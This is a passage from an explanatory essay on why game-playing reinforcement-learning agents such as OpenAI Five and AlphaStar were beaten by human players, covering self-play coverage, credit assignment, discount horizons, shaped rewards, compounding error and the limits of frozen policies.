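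Varying the training opponents gives smaller and less consistent gains. In small StarCraft II battles, *StarCraft+* (2025) found that more varied training opponents improved results against the game's built-in AI in most cases but slightly worsened them in one scenario. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared training a card-game agent against its current version with training it against a selection of its earlier versions. The earlier versions provided more variety but led to slightly worse results when training was limited, perhaps because they were less challenging.

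Which games an agent plays may matter more than how many. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with a strong agent for Go on a small board, which won 69.3% of its games against the program KataGo. Further self-play from an empty board left it at 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. Another version of the training stored the positions from which the agent's estimates of who would win had differed most from the actual result, and started some of the new games there. With the same number of further training rounds, the agent reached 78.2%. Starting from stored positions chosen at random gave no improvement.

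So an agent can stop improving under ordinary self-play while it still has weaknesses that better-chosen games would correct. But the method can only choose among positions that occurred in self-play or that the agent's search considered, so the agent still lacks ideas that never arose in either.

The general view is popular with people who train newer agents built on language models. *SPADE* (2026) describes a growing consensus that the next advances will come from more training environments rather than new algorithms. The survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) says that variety keeps agents from overfitting, but that simply adding more kinds of environment brings diminishing returns.

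*GameSmith* (2026) shows how easy it is to give self-play too much credit. A language model trained on a wide range of computer-generated games won 42.5% of its series on unfamiliar variants, while a model trained on three fixed games won 33.5%. But each model had first learned from examples of its own training games, and they already scored 39.7% and 26.7% before any self-play. The wider range of games may well have helped, but mostly before self-play began.

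### One game in a million

More training exposes an agent to rare plans more often. If a match lasts 45 minutes, 45,000 years of play comes to about 526 million matches, and a plan used in one match in a million would appear in about 526 of them. When the agent competed at The International, it had trained on 10,000 years of play, in which the plan would have appeared about 117 times.

OpenAI Five played about three million matches on an average day of training, so a plan that turns up once in a million matches would appear in only about three a day. The training system used each piece of data about once and then discarded it. A plan that turns up once in a billion matches has a 59% chance of never appearing during training.

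Line-ups are easier to cover. With 17 heroes there are 4.9 million pairings of teams, so 526 million matches would give each pairing about 107 games. With all 117 heroes there would be about 22 quadrillion pairings, and the agent would meet only one in every 43 million. Self-play cannot cover that many, so an agent has to carry over what it learns from one line-up to another. Berner and colleagues found some sign that it can, since early in training an agent with 80 heroes learned only about 20% more slowly than one with 17. But OpenAI ran out of time when it tried to bring 25 heroes up to professional standard.

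These sums treat a plan's frequency as fixed, but training changes it. Suppose a plan needs twenty unusual choices in a row, and a copy of the agent makes each one half the time. The whole plan then appears about once in a million matches, while the first ten choices appear about once in a thousand, or in about half a million of the 526 million matches. If the plan earns a reward only when complete, in nearly all of those half million matches the player wastes time it could have used to collect gold, so training makes the first choices less likely. If the chance of each choice falls from a half to a quarter, the complete plan appears about once in a trillion matches and will almost certainly never appear in 526 million.

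A complete plan can also disappear from training. If it loses to the agent's current habits, copies of the agent that try it will stop using it, and the agent will no longer practise defending against it. If those habits later change, the plan might work again, but few current opponents would still use it. OpenAI Five played a fifth of its games against older versions of itself, which gave it some protection if those versions had used the plan.

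The main weakness in the case for more training is that extra self-play gives the agent the most practice in situations that good copies of it already create, while a person looking for an exploit wants the situations those copies avoid. Irpan recognised this and, despite his confidence in more training, fully expected someone in the public games to find a trick far enough outside the agent's experience to beat it.

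### What a list of fixes can't cover

OpenAI had pointed to this difficulty in 2017. It thought it could patch the one-on-one bot's exploits, but that in five-a-side play they would simply be part of the game. There it would need a system that could handle "totally weird and wacky situations it's never seen". Ten heroes can combine their movements, spells and items in too many ways for anyone to list the gaps and fill them one by one. Randomisation is a partial answer, because an agent that has coped with many odd games may cope with a new one. The Mario results support that hope, at least for levels produced by the same generator as the training levels.

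Another difficulty is that Dota 2 gets an update about every two weeks, and each update can make old experience misleading. According to OpenAI (2018), the company usually trained every major revision of its system from scratch until that year. Berner and colleagues estimate that the project would have taken about 40 months instead of ten if OpenAI had done this after each of some twenty major changes to OpenAI Five.

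OpenAI avoided most of that retraining with a method it called surgery, which transferred the old weights into the altered network. When the agent received a new kind of observation, for example, the weights on the new connections started at zero. The new network therefore played exactly as the old one had until it learned to use the extra information.

Surgery didn't always protect what the agent had learned. One change let the policy, rather than a script, decide when to pay gold to immediately revive a dead hero. The policy made this decision badly at first, and the agent adapted its whole strategy to games in which both teams misused the option. Its overall skill fell sharply. OpenAI had to introduce the change gradually, from none of the training games to all of them, and back off whenever the agent's rating dropped.

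Berner and colleagues found that a single item, the Divine Rapier, could make Rerun get progressively worse against its reference opponents during training. The rapier is a powerful weapon that heroes drop when they die. When they repeated the experiment without it, the agent kept improving. The original OpenAI Five had learned to handle the rapier, possibly because it encountered the item only after months of training, when its heroes already played for the team's reward rather than their own.

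## The view that the learning signal reaches too short a way ahead

After OpenAI Five lost to paiN Gaming, Susan Zhang, a software engineer on the project, told Wired that during training the agent looked at most 14 minutes ahead when judging the effects of its actions (*Pro-‘Dota 2’ Players Fend off Elon Musk’s AI Bots—for Now*, 2018). Zhang said it had no means of planning further ahead and was sure this contributed to its weak long-term strategy.

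If Zhang was right, more games and more varied games would not be enough, because training would still give too little weight to decisions whose benefits come half an hour later. The agent may also have learned too little about late positions because of how OpenAI set its rewards.

### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later reward. Suppose a team wins after 45 minutes, or about 20,000 steps. One of its heroes saved a tower with a well-timed retreat at minute 12, then took a pointless walk at minute 13. Training can't distinguish the retreat from the walk based on the win alone. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026), which deals with agents built on language models, describes how passing the final reward back to every step reinforces useless actions in successful runs and suppresses useful actions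 in failed ones.

These errors average out over enough games, because good retreats occur more often in wins than in losses and pointless walks don't. This takes more games when other actions have more effect on the result. OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that researchers, including its own, had generally expected long games to require new methods. The usual candidate was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses among whole sequences of actions, such as capturing a tower, as well as single steps.

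Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed a different remedy in *RUDDER* (2018). They train a second network to predict a game's total reward from what has happened so far, and reward the agent at each step for the change in that prediction. In the Atari game Bowling, a turn lasts more than 200 frames, and the player receives a reward only at the end. RUDDER moves that reward back to the actions that steer the ball towards the pins. Eduardo Pignatelli and colleagues list RUDDER among the methods for handling delayed reward in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

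Recent work suggests that delay is still a serious obstacle. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) describes an experiment with Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. Agents received no reward until the end of each episode. An agent with a memory, trained with the same kind of algorithm as OpenAI Five, failed to learn. Two methods that spread the final reward over earlier steps did better. They scored similarly in 150-step episodes, but in 1,000-step episodes one scored about twice as high as the other, so the choice of method mattered more as the delay grew. A Dota 2 match is about twenty times longer than those 1,000-step episodes. For language-model agents, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reports that researchers had tested methods of spreading reward over earlier steps only on runs of 5 to 30 turns.

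### The discount horizon

OpenAI Five's training gave less weight to more distant rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is slightly less than 1. Discounting makes learning easier, because an action usually has less influence on what happens much later and distant rewards mostly add noise. But it also makes training undervalue plans whose rewards come late.

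The discount horizon turns γ into a length of time. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, forever. The discounted total is

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying both sides by γ removes the first term, so γS = S − 1, and therefore S = 1/(1 − γ). The endless stream of rewards is worth the same as 1/(1 − γ) steps at full value. If each step takes a time T, those steps last

H = T/(1 − γ).

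For OpenAI Five, each step lasted T = 0.133 seconds. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) gives the final discount factor as 1 − 1/6300, so the horizon was 6,300 steps, or 840 seconds, which is the 14 minutes that Zhang mentioned.

With a horizon of 14 minutes, rewards more than 14 minutes away still count. A reward at time t ahead keeps about e^(−t/H) of its value, where H is the horizon, so a reward exactly at the horizon keeps 37%. The table shows this share for four horizons that OpenAI used at different times.

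| Discount horizon | Reward 1 minute away | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 180 seconds | 72% | 19% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 840 seconds | 93% | 70% | 24% | 4% |
| 1 hour | 98% | 92% | 72% | 47% |

Over the main training run, OpenAI lengthened the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds. Even the early settings were long by the standards of the time. The longest horizon in the paper that introduced OpenAI Five's training algorithm had a half-life of half a second, meaning that a reward lost half its value with each half-second of delay. At a horizon of 840 seconds, the half-life is nearly ten minutes.

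Still, the table gives some support to Zhang's argument. At a horizon of 180 seconds, a payoff 20 minutes away has almost no effect on training. At 840 seconds, it counts for about a quarter of its value, so the agent should still prefer a gain now to one three times as large in 20 minutes.

A short horizon mostly distorts decisions made early in a match, such as the choice at minute 10 or 20 between fighting now and collecting gold for later. It matters less in the last battle of a 50-minute game, when the ancient may fall within a minute, because with an 840-second horizon a reward one minute away loses only 7% of its value. A short horizon could therefore explain why an agent reaches the late game in a poor position, but not why it fights badly once there. The loss to the Chinese stars, who won late with gold they had collected earlier, somewhat fits this pattern.

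Jonathan Raiman, who worked on the agent with Zhang, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same defeat. He told Synced, for *Revenge of the Nerds! Humans Beat Bots at Dota 2 International* (2018), that the agent put long-term goals ahead of short-term reward, and that this might have cost it gold early in the match with paiN. OpenAI had reported in June that the agent gave up gold to group its heroes and attack towers, as professionals often do, and took this as a sign that it was pursuing distant rewards.

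Lengthening the horizon made an already skilled agent stronger, but Rerun surpassed the final OpenAI Five with a horizon that never exceeded 360 seconds. Berner and colleagues concluded that extending the horizon from 360 to 840 seconds had made little difference in the end. However, they based this on games between agents, and an opponent with the same short horizon is unlikely to exploit short-sighted play.

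### Rewards along the way

Discounting matters less if rewards arrive often, and the shaped reward was meant to ensure that they did. OpenAI listed results that players generally consider good and gave each a value. A win was worth 5 to every hero on the team. Destroying an outer tower was worth 2.25, destroying a tower at the edge of the enemy base 4.5, and each unit of gold 0.006 to the hero who collected it. To keep the two sides' rewards in balance, OpenAI subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's own.

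At the start of a 45-minute match, even with the 840-second horizon, the future win adds only about 0.2 to a hero's discounted reward, as much as picking up 33 gold immediately. Early in a match, then, the agent learned mainly from gold, kills and towers, and only indirectly from winning. Whether that helps depends on whether those things lead to a win. The item Roshan drops, for example, gave a reward of 5, as much as winning the match, which may be another reason why the agent's heroes spent so long around the pit.

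OpenAI also reduced every shaped reward as the match went on, multiplying it by 0.6^(minutes/10). At 20 minutes a tower or a kill earned 36% of its original reward, and at 50 minutes about 8%. The reward for winning stayed at 5.

The agent received only about a twelfth of the usual reward for doing something useful at minute 50. This looks like a direct cause of weak late play, but OpenAI introduced the weighting to correct an imbalance in favor of late play. Heroes grow so strong that late play produces far more raw reward than early play. Berner and colleagues explain that without the weighting, training would concentrate on the later stages and ignore the opening.

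Whether the correction went too far depends on how fast raw reward grows. If it grows by two-thirds every ten minutes, the weighting cancels the growth, so minute 50 counts as much in training as minute 5. If reward grows more slowly, late play counts for less. Berner and colleagues do not report a run with only the time weighting switched off, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The weighting also changes the agent's incentives late in a match. The tower that was worth 4.5 at the start is worth 0.35 at minute 50, when a win is still worth 5. The agent then has much more reason to go for the ancient than to collect gold, which is usually right, but training has fewer intermediate rewards to show which actions helped. For plans made earlier, the weighting reduces future rewards further, on top of the discount. At a horizon of 840 seconds, a tower that falls 20 minutes from now keeps 24%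 of its value after discounting and 36% of that after weighting, or about 9%.

A bug in an earlier version of OpenAI Five clearly distorted the learning signal for late positions by giving heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25, which most heroes reach only in long matches. OpenAI had fixed the bug by June 2018, so it can't explain the defeats in August. The version with the bug still beat good amateurs, and OpenAI concluded that an agent can win such matches while serious faults remain hidden in it.

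### A run rewarded only for winning

In a small experiment, OpenAI removed all of these intermediate rewards and trained an agent only on wins and losses, with a horizon of one hour. It learned far more slowly than a comparison agent with the shaped reward. But, to OpenAI's surprise, it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, scoring 155 on a skill scale where the program scored about 100 and random play scored 0. An earlier agent for the one-on-one game, also trained only on wins and losses, took about ten times as long as usual to train and stalled for a while midway, but it reached semi-professional level.

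Berner and colleagues watched the win-only agent's five-a-side games and thought that it played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. This is to be expected given the credit assignment problem. Training can connect a late fight to the result fairly easily because few actions come between them, but thousands of actions follow the opening, and each adds noise.

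Discounting can't be the main reason for the poor opening, because at a horizon of one hour, a win 45 minutes away keeps 47% of its value. A longer horizon gives distant results more weight, but the agent still has to learn which actions caused them.

In this run the agent learned the late game first, which also counts against the view that reinforcement learning is inherently bad at teaching late play. If OpenAI Five was weak late in a match, the more likely reasons are its shaped reward, the shortage of late positions in its training games, or the position it had reached by then.

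The agent in Crafter, by contrast, learned nothing useful from a single final reward. Self-play may explain part of the difference, because every match has a winner and so even a beginner regularly gets a reward to learn from. OpenAI's experiment was also large by other standards, although it was small compared with OpenAI Five.

### Two seconds at a time

Another limit comes from how training adjusts a network with a memory. To improve what the LSTM stores, the algorithm has to trace how a number stored at one step affected the actions at later steps. Tracing this through a whole match would take far too much computation, so OpenAI cut the record of each match into stretches of 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds, and traced effects only within each stretch. Yet Raiman and colleagues report that the agent learned to play games up to an hour long.

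The cuts limit the tracing, but the LSTM's memory still carries over from each stretch to the next, so something the agent saw at minute 5 can influence what it does at minute 6. Training can't directly reinforce storing that information, because the benefit comes too late. But the same weights operate at every step, so a network that has learned to hold useful information for two seconds may hold it for much longer.

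Credit for a late success reaches earlier actions through the value estimate, the agent's running prediction of the reward still to come. Suppose the agent has learned that a team usually wins within a minute of destroying the last tower. Its estimate then jumps when the tower falls, so training doesn't have to wait for the win to credit the actions that destroyed it. Soon the estimate rises earlier, when the heroes gather unopposed near the tower, and training credits the actions that brought them there. Over many games, credit moves back from the end of the match towards the beginning.

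OpenAI Five relied heavily on value estimates during training. A 45-minute match was split into about 79 records of 34 seconds each, and only the last contained the result. For the others, the training algorithm used the value estimate at the end of the record in place of everything that happened afterwards. Even within a record, it gave most weight to changes in the estimate over the next 20 steps or so, which lasted less than three seconds.

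If the estimate is wrong for a type of late position, the error affects every earlier decision that leads there. Estimates are most likely to be wrong for rare positions, because the agent has had little chance to learn how they turn out. A lack of varied late positions and a weak signal about distant consequences can therefore make each other worse. Berner and colleagues suspect a similar cause for Rerun's trouble with the Divine Rapier, which can pass from one side to the other and may have made rewards too variable for the agent to learn a reliable estimate.

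Raiman and colleagues looked for plans in the agent's memory by training small networks to predict coming events, such as which enemy building a hero would help to destroy, from the numbers in the LSTM. They tested the networks on 1,000 self-play games and found evidence of plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against OG, the networks predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the heroes were about to carry it out. In the second game, the networks predicted an attack on a tower inside OG's base, then stopped predicting it when an enemy hero arrived to defend the tower.

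Ninety seconds is about forty times the length of a training stretch, so the short stretches did not confine the agent to two-second plans. Ninety seconds is also far less than 14 minutes, but the small networks had a discount horizon of only two minutes and would probably have missed anything that took much longer. A correct prediction also doesn't prove that the agent had a plan. The memory may simply have recorded that the heroes were strong and standing near a tower, which would be enough to guess what would happen next.

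### How mistakes add up

A long match also gives an agent more time to make a losing mistake. If the chance of one is 1% in each minute, the agent has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of getting through 20 minutes without one, and a 61% chance (0.99^50) of getting through 50. This effect, called compounding error, makes long tasks riskier even for an agent that plays as well in minute 50 as in minute 5.

The calculation leaves out the opponents, who make mistakes too. Suppose the human team has a 3% chance of a losing mistake each minute, and whichever side makes one first loses. The agent then wins about three matches in four, whether the first mistake comes at minute 10 or minute 50. Long matches are worse for the agent than short ones only if its rate of mistakes rises relative to the human team's. Compounding error is a better explanation of failures in long tasks without an opponent.

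Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake in one minute doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the next. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested this assumption on language-model agents that carry out chains of linked requests to software services. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, passed 94.9% of the tasks on average when it did them one at a time. If errors were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-task chains (0.949^20 ≈ 0.35). It completed 72.7%. Lenient grading probably accounts for some of the gap, because the test didn't check every earlier step in a chain. But a model that handled the early tasks in a chain also tended to handle the later ones, so failures clustered in certain chains.

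One error can also make another more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when an agent departed from the usual sequence of steps, its chance of departing again at the next step was 22.7 percentage points higher. Much of the evidence for such effects is observational, so hard tasks may instead be causing several errors each.

The same paper offers a simple model in which survival over a long run depends mainly on recovering from errors. A run is sound, damaged or lost. At each step, a damaged run has a chance b of being lost and a chance r of recovering, so an error ends in failure with probability b/(b + r). If both chances are 10%, half of all errors are fatal, but if the agent raises its chance of recovery to 40%, only a fifth are.

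*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that when nothing was visibly broken, language-model agents caught their own mistake in only about one run in seven. In Dota 2, a lost fight is hard to miss, but it still puts the losing team at a disadvantage because the winners go into the next fight stronger. Later versions of OpenAI Five learned to play when behind, even though training still split each match into the same two-second stretches.

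## The view that a frozen policy cannot learn from its opponent

An agent's weights don't change during a match, so an opponent who finds a weakness can use it again. More varied training games and a longer discount horizon would improve the policy the agent starts with, but the weights would still be fixed once play began. A person who loses in a strange way can think about it and try something else in the next game. On this view, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar were very skilled but had little ability to learn from the people they played.

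Greg Brockman made a similar point the day after OpenAI Five beat OG. In a post that Packt Hub (2019) reproduces, he compared the agent to an insect, trained on an evolutionary timescale and acting on ingrained instincts. He wrote that these instincts could handle even unexpected events, but that the agent "can't quickly adapt to pick up new skills".

### Buying skill with experience

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes a general argument for separating skill from the ability to acquire it. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Judging this requires knowing not only the system's score but also what it knew at the start, how much it practiced, and how far the test differed from the practice.

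A high score at a game is good evidence that a person can learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it and can probably learn other difficult things. The same inference fails for a program, because its makers can build in the knowledge or supply practice until the score is high enough, which Chollet calls "buying" skill.

Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a good action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. With unlimited practice games to fill the table, this program could play any video game well. It could even handle small surprises, because slightly different situations usually call for the same action. But a truly new strategy leads to situations where the action in the nearest entry may be a bad one, and adding more ordinary games to the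 table doesn't fix that. Chollet thought that the neural networks of 2019 worked in much the same way.

He called OpenAI Five "very brittle" because, within days of its public release, non-champions had found ways to beat it reliably despite its 45,000 years of play. "Reliably" is too strong, since even the teams that beat it at least once won only 24% of their games against it. The one-on-one bot of 2017 would have been a better example.

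Chollet also distinguishes what a system can handle by itself from what its developers have prepared it for. The one-on-one bot recovered from Pajkatt's early magic wand only because OpenAI's staff noticed the weakness, which a human player would have had to notice alone.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts Chollet's definition, which treats it as the whole of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the definition may be tied too closely to the abstract puzzles Chollet designed to test it. These objections matter little for Dota 2 or StarCraft II, because an agent that can't acquire skill during a series is at a disadvantage however intelligence is defined.

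### Fifty games against the same agent

After OG lost, the commentator Purge asked the team's captain, N0tail, whether OG could win at least one of five more games. In the answer Irpan quotes, N0tail was sure OG would win one of the five, expected it to win more often over ten games, and believed that over 50 it would start winning "very very reliably". He later added that the agent had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision, meaning which parts of the map each team can see.

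A simple model shows why the number of games could matter so much. Suppose OG tries one new idea per game until it finds an exploit that always works, and each idea has a 5% chance of being one. OG then has a 23% chance of finding an exploit within five games, 40% within ten and 92% within 50. Against a frozen policy, OG can repeat the exploit in every remaining game, so it wins about 32 of the 50 games on average. If the agent learned to counter each exploit after losing to it once, OG would have to keep finding new ones and would win only 2.5 games on average.

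The model applies only if exploits exist and OG could find them. An unbeatable strategy would lose nothing by staying the same. N0tail also had good reason to be optimistic about a rematch, and OpenAI retired the agent before OG could play its 50 games.

The public games in Arena are a weaker test of his prediction than they seem. Teams played an average of 2.3 competitive games each, and even those that won at least once averaged only about six. The games showed that the agent was very hard to beat in the first few attempts, but few teams played long enough to show what would happen by the fiftieth.

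OpenAI Five had far more experience than its opponents. According to GamesBeat, everyone's play in Arena, with and against OpenAI Five, came to 10.7 years of game time, roughly what self-play generated every 12 minutes. This total appears to count each player's time separately, since 39,356 people playing for two and a half hours each would make about 11 years. Self-play averaged 250 years of matches a day, so 12 minutes yields 2.1 years, or 10.4 if each of a team's five heroes counts separately.

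On the same basis, the 50 games N0tail asked for would last about 37 hours, and self-play produced that much play every second and a half. OG's players already had years of experience with Dota 2, so they only needed to learn how to beat one particular opponent, and N0tail thought 50 games would be enough for that.

OpenAI could in principle have let the weights change during play, but 50 games would have barely changed them. Each update in training used between one and three million steps of play, according to Berner and colleagues. At 20,000 steps per game, 50 games provide about a million steps, enough for a single update. By early April 2019, the agent had received about seven million updates.

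Training repeatedly on the same matches would not have easily solved this. In small tests early in training, using each piece of data two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning, and using it eight times sometimes prevented the agent from learning to play competently. Freezing the weights was therefore only part of the problem, because the training method was also far too slow to learn from one opponent. OpenAI described reducing the experience needed as a next challenge for reinforcement learning.

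### What can change when the weights cannot

A frozen policy can still behave differently against different opponents, because the internal state of the agent's LSTM changes throughout a match even though its weights don't.

In OpenAI Five, these numbers reflected how a match was going. OpenAI trained a small additional network that used them to estimate the agent's chance of winning. In the first game against OG, the estimate fell about five minutes in, when OG killed three of the agent's heroes in quick succession. The estimate rose to 95% at about 18 minutes, after the agent had killed three of OG's heroes in a row. This shows that the agent kept track of who was ahead, but an agent can do that without recording anything about its opponents' habits.

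To adapt to an opponent, the network has to store what that opponent tends to do and act on it later. It can learn to do this in training if it often meets opponents who differ in ways that affect how it should play. This is a form of meta-learning. Training changes the weights slowly over millions of matches, and the finished weights let the agent learn about its opponent within a single match. Language models have a similar ability, called in-context learning, to learn from the text they are given.

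Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares adjusting weights in training to human evolution, and in-context learning to human learning. This is close to Brockman's comparison with an insect but leads to a more hopeful conclusion. Evolution also produced animals that learn a great deal during their lives, so training that resembles evolution doesn't by itself limit an agent to fixed instincts. Whether the agent can learn during a match depends on whether its training rewarded doing so.

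### Two ambushers and a follower

A small invented game shows when such training leads to adaptation. In each match, an agent must cross a river ten times, choosing the north or south crossing each time. One training opponent always ambushes the north crossing, and another always ambushes the south. The agent can't tell at the start which one it is playing.

An agent trained only against the north ambusher learns to cross in the south every time, so it never needs to remember where an ambush took place. If it then meets the south ambusher, it walks into all ten ambushes. Its LSTM may well record each one, but the agent never learned to respond by changing where it crosses.

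An agent trained equally against both opponents has a reason to use its memory. It picks its first crossing at random and is ambushed half the time. If it is ambushed, it uses the other crossing from then on; otherwise, it keeps using the first. Either way it avoids any later ambushes, so it averages half an ambush per match. Its weights are the same against both opponents, but it behaves differently because it remembers different events.

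Now add a third opponent, a follower, who waits wherever the agent last crossed. The agent never met a follower in training. At least two different rules would have worked perfectly against the two ambushers:

- **First crossing decides.** The agent works out from its first crossing which side is safe and stays there. Against the follower, it crosses safely once and then walks into nine ambushes.
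- **Latest ambush decides.** The agent avoids whichever crossing it was last ambushed at. It is ambushed at the second crossing, switches, crosses safely once, and is ambushed again on its next attempt, for a total of five.

| Ambushes in ten crossings, on average | Trained against the north ambusher only | Trained against both, first crossing decides | Trained against both, latest ambush decides |
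|---|---|---|---|
| North ambusher | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| South ambusher | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Follower | 9 | 9 | 5 |

A person who recognised the follower's habit could avoid every ambush by alternating between the crossings, but neither trained rule does this. The two rules also score the same in training, so the reward can't favour the one that copes better with the follower. An agent that adapts well to the opponents it trained with may therefore adapt badly, or not at all, to a new kind of opponent.

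### How much the agents had reason to adapt

OpenAI Five's training gave it only a modest incentive to study its opponents, which were all current or older versions of itself. The older versions could play differently, but it never trained against humans with plans of their own. The two-second training stretches were also far too short to directly reinforce remembering an ambush until the next one, which might come minutes later.

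OpenAI Five's expectations about other players came from playing copies of itself. When OG picked Riki, a hero who can turn invisible, the agent rated the choice as the best available to OG. But Berner and colleagues note that people play Riki very differently from the agent, so its estimate applied to a game between two copies of OpenAI Five.

Both agents also trained on single matches. AlphaStar's policy receives observations only from the current game, so it has no record of earlier games against the same player. If it had learned to recognise a cannon rush by the end of one game, it would have had to learn this again in the next, whereas a human player in a series can use what they learned in earlier games. Carrying AlphaStar's memory over between games would not have been enough, because training had never rewarded using it that way.

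AlphaStar had more varied opponents, since its league produced almost 900 different players, but it could still fail to change strategy. Comments under *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describe five games that a later version played against Serral, the 2018 world champion, who plays Zerg. AlphaStar won four and lost the one it played as Terran. In that game, it built units that could stop an early Zerg attack but were weak against a later army, and it kept building them until it lost, even after Serral's stronger units had destroyed its armies.

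According to the commenter, AlphaStar's own Zerg agents had never worked out how to play the late game, so its Terran agent never had to learn how to answer them. If so, AlphaStar resembled the first agent in the river game. It could observe its armies dying, but its training had not taught it to respond by building something else. Too little variety in training may have caused this failure to adapt, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

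According to another comment under the post, a streamer who played AlphaStar at the same event won seven of ten games and had largely figured it out by the end. N0tail predicted this pattern, but the evidence here is one viewer's account of ten games.

Memory also doesn't help with events the agent never observes. Huang and colleagues found that AlphaStar rarely scouted. According to the LessWrong comments, which are based on a broadcast in which Vinyals and Wünsch discussed the agent, AlphaStar did look for certain enemy buildings early in the game, but it was worse at scouting than at other parts of play, and this limited some of its strategies.

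### Fixed strategies in games that change

*Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, February 2026) tested what happens to fixed strategies when a game changes. The first game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect in each round. In the standard version, each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing.

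Kejriwal and colleagues ran 30 strategies against each other for 100 rounds per pair, then repeated the tournament under 20 different sets of payoffs. They converted the results so that the two players' scores in each pairing added up to 1, and compared each strategy's average score before and after the payoffs changed. The shift in average score was statistically significant at the 99% level for 27 strategies and at the 95% level for one more. The other two, Appeaser and Adaptive Tit for Tat, showed no significant shift.

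These significant shifts are weaker evidence that fixed strategies are fragile than they first appear, because a shift can be an improvement. The scores in every pairing add up to 1, so the average across all strategies is always 0.5, and when some strategies lose ground others must gain it. In one version, a lone cooperator received 15,200 points and the defector 1,110, and the strategies that cooperated more did better than before. Most of the strategies followed the same rules whatever the payoffs were, so their scores changed mainly because the same behaviour now earned different points.

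Always cooperating and always defecting gave average scores from about 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the payoffs. The scores for Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, varied much less. Its rule never changes, but its behaviour depends on the opponent, so the result supports the idea that a fixed policy with some memory can be steadier than one without.

The second game was two-player poker, with ten strategies, five rule changes and 1,000 hands per pair. Swapping the players' hidden cards before the end of a hand had the largest effect, shifting a player's share of the money by about 0.09 on average. Allowing players only to bet everything or fold after the first shared cards were dealt shifted it by about 0.07. The other three changes had less effect. The strategy that acted at random had the highest average score under the changed rules. Even in ordinary poker, one of the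 two most elaborate strategies ended up with only 24% of the money against the random one, which suggests that the ten strategies were weak overall.

Almost all of these strategies were simple hand-written rules, although three used a basic form of reinforcement learning. The experiment also changed the game and kept the opponents the same, whereas the people who beat OpenAI Five and AlphaStar changed their strategies while the rules stayed the same. The experiment shows that a strategy can depend heavily on the conditions it was made for, but it doesn't show how well a large network with a memory would respond to a new opponent.

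### Playing alongside people

OpenAI Five's games with human teammates are the best evidence that a frozen policy can cope with something new. In training, copies of the agent had controlled all five heroes on a team. At the event where the agent beat OG, OpenAI put two people and three copies of the agent on each side. OpenAI had considered such a match for The International the previous year, but had assumed the agent would need special training. It was very surprised by how well the match worked without any.

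Sheever, a Dota 2 presenter who played in the match, said one of the agent's heroes had given his life for her. OpenAI's testers also reported feeling supported by the agent. Arena also offered a cooperative mode, and players chose it for about 35,000 of the 42,729 matches.

How OpenAI built the agent may partly explain this success. The five copies of the network had separate memories and could not send each other messages, so each had always had to respond to what its teammates visibly did. When a person took over one of the heroes, the other copies saw a teammate who moved and fought in unusual ways, but their own task stayed the same. Training with random line-ups had probably also prepared them for many combinations of heroes.

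The agent's play alongside humans counts against the strictest version of Chollet's comparison with a lookup table, since no training game had included a human teammate. But OpenAI did not report how much stronger or weaker a mixed team was than five copies of the agent. Each side in the exhibition match had two human players, so the result did not measure how well the agent cooperated. A person who enjoys playing with the agent may also forgive mistakes that an opponent would exploit.

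Cooperative play also fits Brockman's comparison, because he had said that the agent's instincts could handle the unexpected. He thought it couldn't pick up new skills quickly. To show that it could, the agent would have had to work better with the same person at the end of an evening than at the beginning, or stop falling for a trick after losing to it a few times. Playing well with a stranger from the first minute shows that its existing skills carried over to a new situation, which is valuable but doesn't require learning during play.

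## The view that self-play leaves strategies untested

A frozen policy is a handicap only if some opponent can beat it. According to the last of the four main explanations, self-play doesn't guarantee an unbeatable policy, because it tests an agent only against strategies that copies of the agent happen to use. The agent can beat every copy and still lose to a strategy that none of them uses.

### When strength is not a ladder

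Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, set out what self-play takes for granted. In a transitive game, each agent has a rating, and the result between two agents depends only on the difference in their ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

Here φ(v, w) is agent v's advantage over agent w, such as its chance of winning minus one half, and f is the rating. An agent that raises its rating does better against every opponent, so beating its latest copy is real progress.

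Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game in which both sides have the same options, and one side's gain is the other's loss, is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a cyclic game, each agent's advantages and disadvantages across all opponents add up to zero, so every gain against some opponents comes with a loss against others. The cyclic part produces non-transitive strategies, which beat one another in a circle.

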